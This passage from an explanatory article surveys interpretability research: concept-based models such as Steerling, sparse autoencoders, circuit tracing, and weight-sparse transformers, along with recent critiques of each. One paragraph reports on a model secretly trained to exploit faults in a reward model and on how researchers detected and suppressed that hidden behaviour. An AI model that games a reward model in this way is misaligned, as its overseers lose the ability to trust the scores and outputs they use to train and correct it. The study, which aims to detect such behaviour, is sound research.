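Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends entirely on GSM8K. It scored only 14.0 on that benchmark before mid-training, which added a large amount of mathematics. The comparison therefore reflects the choice of data as much as the performance lost by using concepts.

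To isolate the effect of concepts on loss, Guide Labs trained small models with and without them on the same data, including both models that write from left to right and models that fill in masks. The models with concepts had slightly higher losses, a difference the company describes as a small offset that stays fixed with scale. But in the fitted curves, loss falls slightly faster with computation for the models with concepts, probably because the fixed list of concepts burdens small models most. The list accounts for about 89% of the weights in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling. The effect at eight billion weights is an extrapolation, because the largest of these runs used about 250 times less computation than Steerling and Guide Labs did not train an ordinary model of Steerling's size on the same data.

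The more surprising finding is that interpretability improved with scale. As the small models grew, they detected named concepts more accurately, kept named and discovered concepts more separate, relied less on the remainder, and had concepts that matched their names better. Guide Labs used these trends to predict Steerling's results:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 91.9% | 87.6% |
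| Match between concepts and names, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Dependence between named and discovered parts (lower is better) | 2.19 | 1.55 |

The fourth measure, the loss on concept labels, came out almost exactly as predicted. The measurements don't fully support Guide Labs's conclusion that its models become easier to understand as they grow. Three of the four track goals the models were directly trained to meet, and larger models usually meet training goals better. Nobody tested whether people could predict or correct a larger model's behavior more easily. But the results are some evidence against the fear that a larger model would learn to work around its concepts.

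### Similar passages are not sources

A novelist might hope to use Steerling to find which sentences of an answer came from their book. For a finished model, researchers usually estimate this with influence functions, which calculate how the weights would have changed if one passage had counted slightly less in training. An exact calculation requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which means 64 billion billion entries for a model with eight billion weights. Researchers use approximations, but Guide Labs decided not to estimate influence at all.

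The system searches for training passages similar to what Steerling writes. A separate, smaller model turned each of the 11 billion training passages into a vector. When Steerling writes a passage, the system averages Steerling's internal vectors for it, and a small network converts the average into the kind of vector the separate model produces. The system then returns the training passages with the nearest vectors. In a test of the search itself, the top ten results included a known passage 96.8% of the time.

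The search finds similar passages but doesn't show whether they influenced the model. If a thousand web pages explain compound interest in nearly the same words, the search may return any of them, including one whose removal from the training data would have changed nothing. One of the passages returned for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational was the opening of an article called "Changing culture through language". The March post on alignment refers to tracing behavior to "specific training influences", but the June report states that the method does not measure influence.

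Even the similarity only partly reflects Steerling's own representation. According to the June report, such a search reflects the model's own representation when the same network produces both the predictions and the search vectors. But the vectors in the index come from the other model, and the translating network learned to imitate that model's vectors for the same text. If it imitated them perfectly, the search would return exactly what the other model would have found by reading the output itself, without access to Steerling's internal activity.

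Outsiders can't easily examine training data attribution in Guide Labs' *Steerling*. The public release does not directly support it, according to the package page, which asks interested users to contact the company. The release does include tools for attributing an output to concepts and to words in the prompt.

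## Circuits in dense and weight-sparse models

Guide Labs built named concepts into Steerling from the start. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead take a model trained in the ordinary way and try to work out what it computes. They look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that together produce a particular behavior. If they succeed, a monolithic model can be inspectable without any special parts or any loss of performance.

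Ordinary models are dense, meaning almost none of their weights are zero, and their circuits tend to be large and tangled. A team at OpenAI has therefore tried training models with nearly all the weights held at zero, so that their circuits are small.

### More features than neurons

Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things, which complicates the obvious approach of starting with individual neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Samanta and colleagues studied this in very small networks.

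Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are equally far apart. To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results and sets the total to zero if it is negative.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
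|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The layer handles single features perfectly but gives weaker readings when two occur together. This is a good tradeoff if most features are rare. But neuron 1 responds to all three features, so a person who looks at it alone will not find a clear meaning.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It approximates the model's internal vector x as

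x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a learned direction and each z is the strength of that feature, usually zero. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|,

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most features switched off. There are often 32 times as many features as dimensions. To name a feature, a person or a language model looks at the texts on which it is active.

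### A readable substitute

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic study, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for a model's feed-forward networks. Each of its features reads the model's internal vector at one layer and adds to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

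The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add back whatever it got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. These corrections guarantee that the substitute's output matches the original's exactly. As with the remainder in Steerling, the match is therefore no evidence that the features explain much.

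The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature affects the others on that prompt. The effect of feature s on feature t is

aₛ · wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the weight connecting the two. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its input. A full graph can have millions of connections, so a program keeps only the most influential parts, and a person sorts features with similar meanings into groups.

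### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

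In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas group and the capital group both feed features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin features, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

The researchers tested this in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it produce words that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

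That is good evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state, but the tests are coarse. The researchers pushed whole groups of features to negative values, which goes further than switching them off, and Ameisen and colleagues say they usually tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that another team had secretly trained to exploit faults in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The training text included invented documents about a study of such faults. In ordinary text, one feature responded almost exclusively to those faults, but it was also active on all 100 of a set of short chat prompts, and on only one of the same 100 questions without the chat format. After writing a poem on request, the model often added a second poem about the task. Suppressing features related to the faults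 cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. Studying the model after training had the advantage that nobody needed to build a concept for these faults into it beforehand. However, the researchers knew what the other team had done, so the test was easier than finding an unknown problem.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they estimate that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

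Part of the computation is in the error nodes. The largest substitute for Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues got the error down to about 11.5% for a smaller, 18-layer model. When they ran that substitute without corrections, it chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest tokens. When Haiku refused a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why it refused.

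The graphs also don't explain attention patterns, which the method copies. For example, when given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happens in the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes many graphs "essentially useless". A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through pairs of features.

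The substitute may also reach the right answer in a different way from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

### Progress and criticism in 2026

Much of the manual work may soon be unnecessary. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features. In 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step. They also had it annotate 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and pick out the ones a person should look at. In a May 2026 study, Anthropic trained Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language (listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a relay of the company's research feed).

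Tracing circuits may even be possible without the substitute. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a dense model's own feed-forward neurons describe its computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They traced circuits directly through those neurons. This is compatible with superposition, since a behavior can depend on few neurons even if each also does other things.

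Other researchers doubt that the features are the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. They tested four kinds of autoencoder, and each explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activity well even when most of its features are wrong.

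They then trained autoencoders on real models while holding some components at or near random starting values. On a test of how well human-style descriptions fit features, these autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On targeted edits, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The standard tests therefore can't show that features are real. But the mildest restriction only required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. A direction can meet that requirement with 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts something meaningful, so this version could still learn a good deal.

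*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies a fault in the kind of substitute that Anthropic used. In a small logical network with a known circuit, the transcoder replaced a chain of steps with several one-step routes that gave the same answers. The penalty on active features encourages this because representing intermediate steps requires more of them. The direct route from Dallas to Austin could therefore be a real shortcut in Haiku or a product of the method. The two-step route is less suspect because this fault omits steps rather than adding them, and the California test supports it.

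The graphs can also fail to predict the effects of a change. In many autoencoders, only the k features with the highest scores are active. Suppose k is 2 and features A, B and C score 5, 3 and 2.9. If a change in an earlier layer lowers B's score to 2.8, C replaces it, so B's activation falls from 3 to 0 and C's rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard graph keeps the original selection and predicts only that B's activation falls to 2.8. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) switched off single features in small Pythia models and found that the next layer's selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases.

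In one pair of autoencoders, repeating the selection after the predicted change cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1. But on a grammar task, the corrected features predicted the model's output less accurately than the standard ones. The features that entered or left the selection implied a larger change than the model made. Li did not test Anthropic's transcoders, which use fixed thresholds instead of a top-k rule.

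### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code as an alternative to dense models. After each gradient update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero.

Suppose a matrix has four weights and may keep two. After one update they are 0.9, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1, so the program keeps 0.9 and 0.4 and sets the others to zero. The next batch of code changes the four weights by −0.1, +0.5, −0.2 and 0, which gives 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Now the program keeps the first and second. A weight at zero can return because the program still computes its gradient.

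Training a weight-sparse model starts with every weight in use and gradually lowers the number allowed to be nonzero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons. An MoE model, by contrast, skips whole experts, but almost all the weights inside them are nonzero. Its experts may respond mainly to grammar, as EMO's developers found in an ordinary MoE.

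To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. They gave every node an on-off switch, a node being a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the model's internal vector. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current prompt. A program then learns which switches to leave on by minimizing

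task loss + c × number of nodes left on,

where c sets how strongly it favors small circuits. The target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

A circuit is sufficient if the model still does the task with every other node switched off. It is necessary if switching off only the circuit ruins performance. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits pass both tests.

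### A circuit that closes quotation marks

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that matches the closing mark to the opening one has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

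The table shows four tokens with invented numbers. The head scores the quotation mark 5 and every other token 0, and the attention weight is each token's resulting share of attention.

| Token | Detector | Type of mark | Attention weight | Copied to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Opening double mark | 1 | +1 | 0.98 | +0.98 |
| good | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| morning | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |

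A positive total favors a closing double mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the total would be −0.98 and the model would close it with a single mark.

A second circuit allowed a more convincing test because the explanation of how it works predicted a new error, rather than only fitting the examples used to find it. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an opening-bracket signal over the text so far and checking whether the average exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, and the model correctly treats the list as nested. In 40 tokens they average only 0.05, so the model should wrongly treat the list as flat. Gao and colleagues found that long nested lists do cause this error in the whole model, and also in dense models of similar ability.

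The researchers chose three circuits to study by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. Even in the quotation-mark circuit, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text. The more complicated circuits would be hard to find without a task to guide the search.

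### Smaller circuits, weaker models

At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller on average than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The two models were not matched in size. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves its predictions and shrinks its circuits, but the researchers have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable.

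Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics cards are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros prevent them from using their fastest hardware. If the same ratio applied to the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, training it would cost $275 million to $2.75 billion instead of $2.75 million. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the extra computation "a terrible cost", and the team does not expect the method to produce frontier models.

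*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many feed-forward neurons can be active at once, a milder restriction than limiting how many weights are nonzero. Most neurons in its main model have a single recognizable meaning, and a moderately wider network can make up for the lost performance.

### Doubts about the circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiments with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. But the search could also find circuits for tasks the model did not perform. In one test, the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which makes no sense in the sentences used. A circuit of about 30 nodes got over 95% of these right, compared with the roughly 10 nodes needed for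 the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

This undermines the test for sufficiency. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can select a set that gives almost any answer once everything else is turned off. Drori also found nodes that had different meanings in the pruned and full models. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the search used only sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right word a probability of 81% in those sentences.

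Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Drori also used a harsher way of switching nodes off than OpenAI did, setting them to zero instead of their average. Gao and colleagues had warned that their own tests fall short of the strictest standard, in which any irrelevant node could take any value it normally has.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. If L is the normal loss, L₀ the loss without the weight and Lᵣ the loss with it restored under the rule, the share recovered is

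1 − (Lᵣ − L)/(L₀ − L).

A rule for where a weight matters is good if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. In one sparse model, for example, a weight mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted".

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
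| Sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to describe, despite the problems with the search for circuits. But most of the remaining weights have no reliable description, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight contributes.

### The model or a substitute

Circuit tracing explains a substitute for the original model, and experiments on the original then check parts of the explanation. A weight-sparse circuit has the clear advantage of consisting of the model's own weights. However, Drori showed that the pruned version can still behave differently from the full model, so it too can be a kind of substitute.

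Studying a sparse model doesn't directly explain Claude or any other dense model, because the two are different models. Gao and colleagues tried to connect them with bridges, small networks that translate a dense model's internal vectors into those of a sparse model and back. They trained a sparse model together with its bridges so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. The models had four layers, and the bridges bring back the problem of whether a translation is faithful.

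A developer who wants to investigate a large model today has to use circuit tracing or a similar method. Weight-sparse models are more useful for learning what a complete explanation looks like, and perhaps which mechanisms to look for in larger models.

### No way back to the source

Even with a perfect circuit, a novelist could not tell whether the model had learned something from their book, because many texts can train the same feature. Lindsey and colleagues could connect their feature for reward-model faults to particular documents because they already knew about those documents.

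A circuit also does not let anyone withdraw a source. Switching off a feature is only suppression, and using a circuit to edit the weights would be another form of approximate unlearning.

Holding most weights at zero does not help either, because each source also influences which weights stay nonzero. In the example with four weights, one batch of code made the second weight nonzero again and sent the third to zero. Deleting that code afterwards would not restore the third weight.
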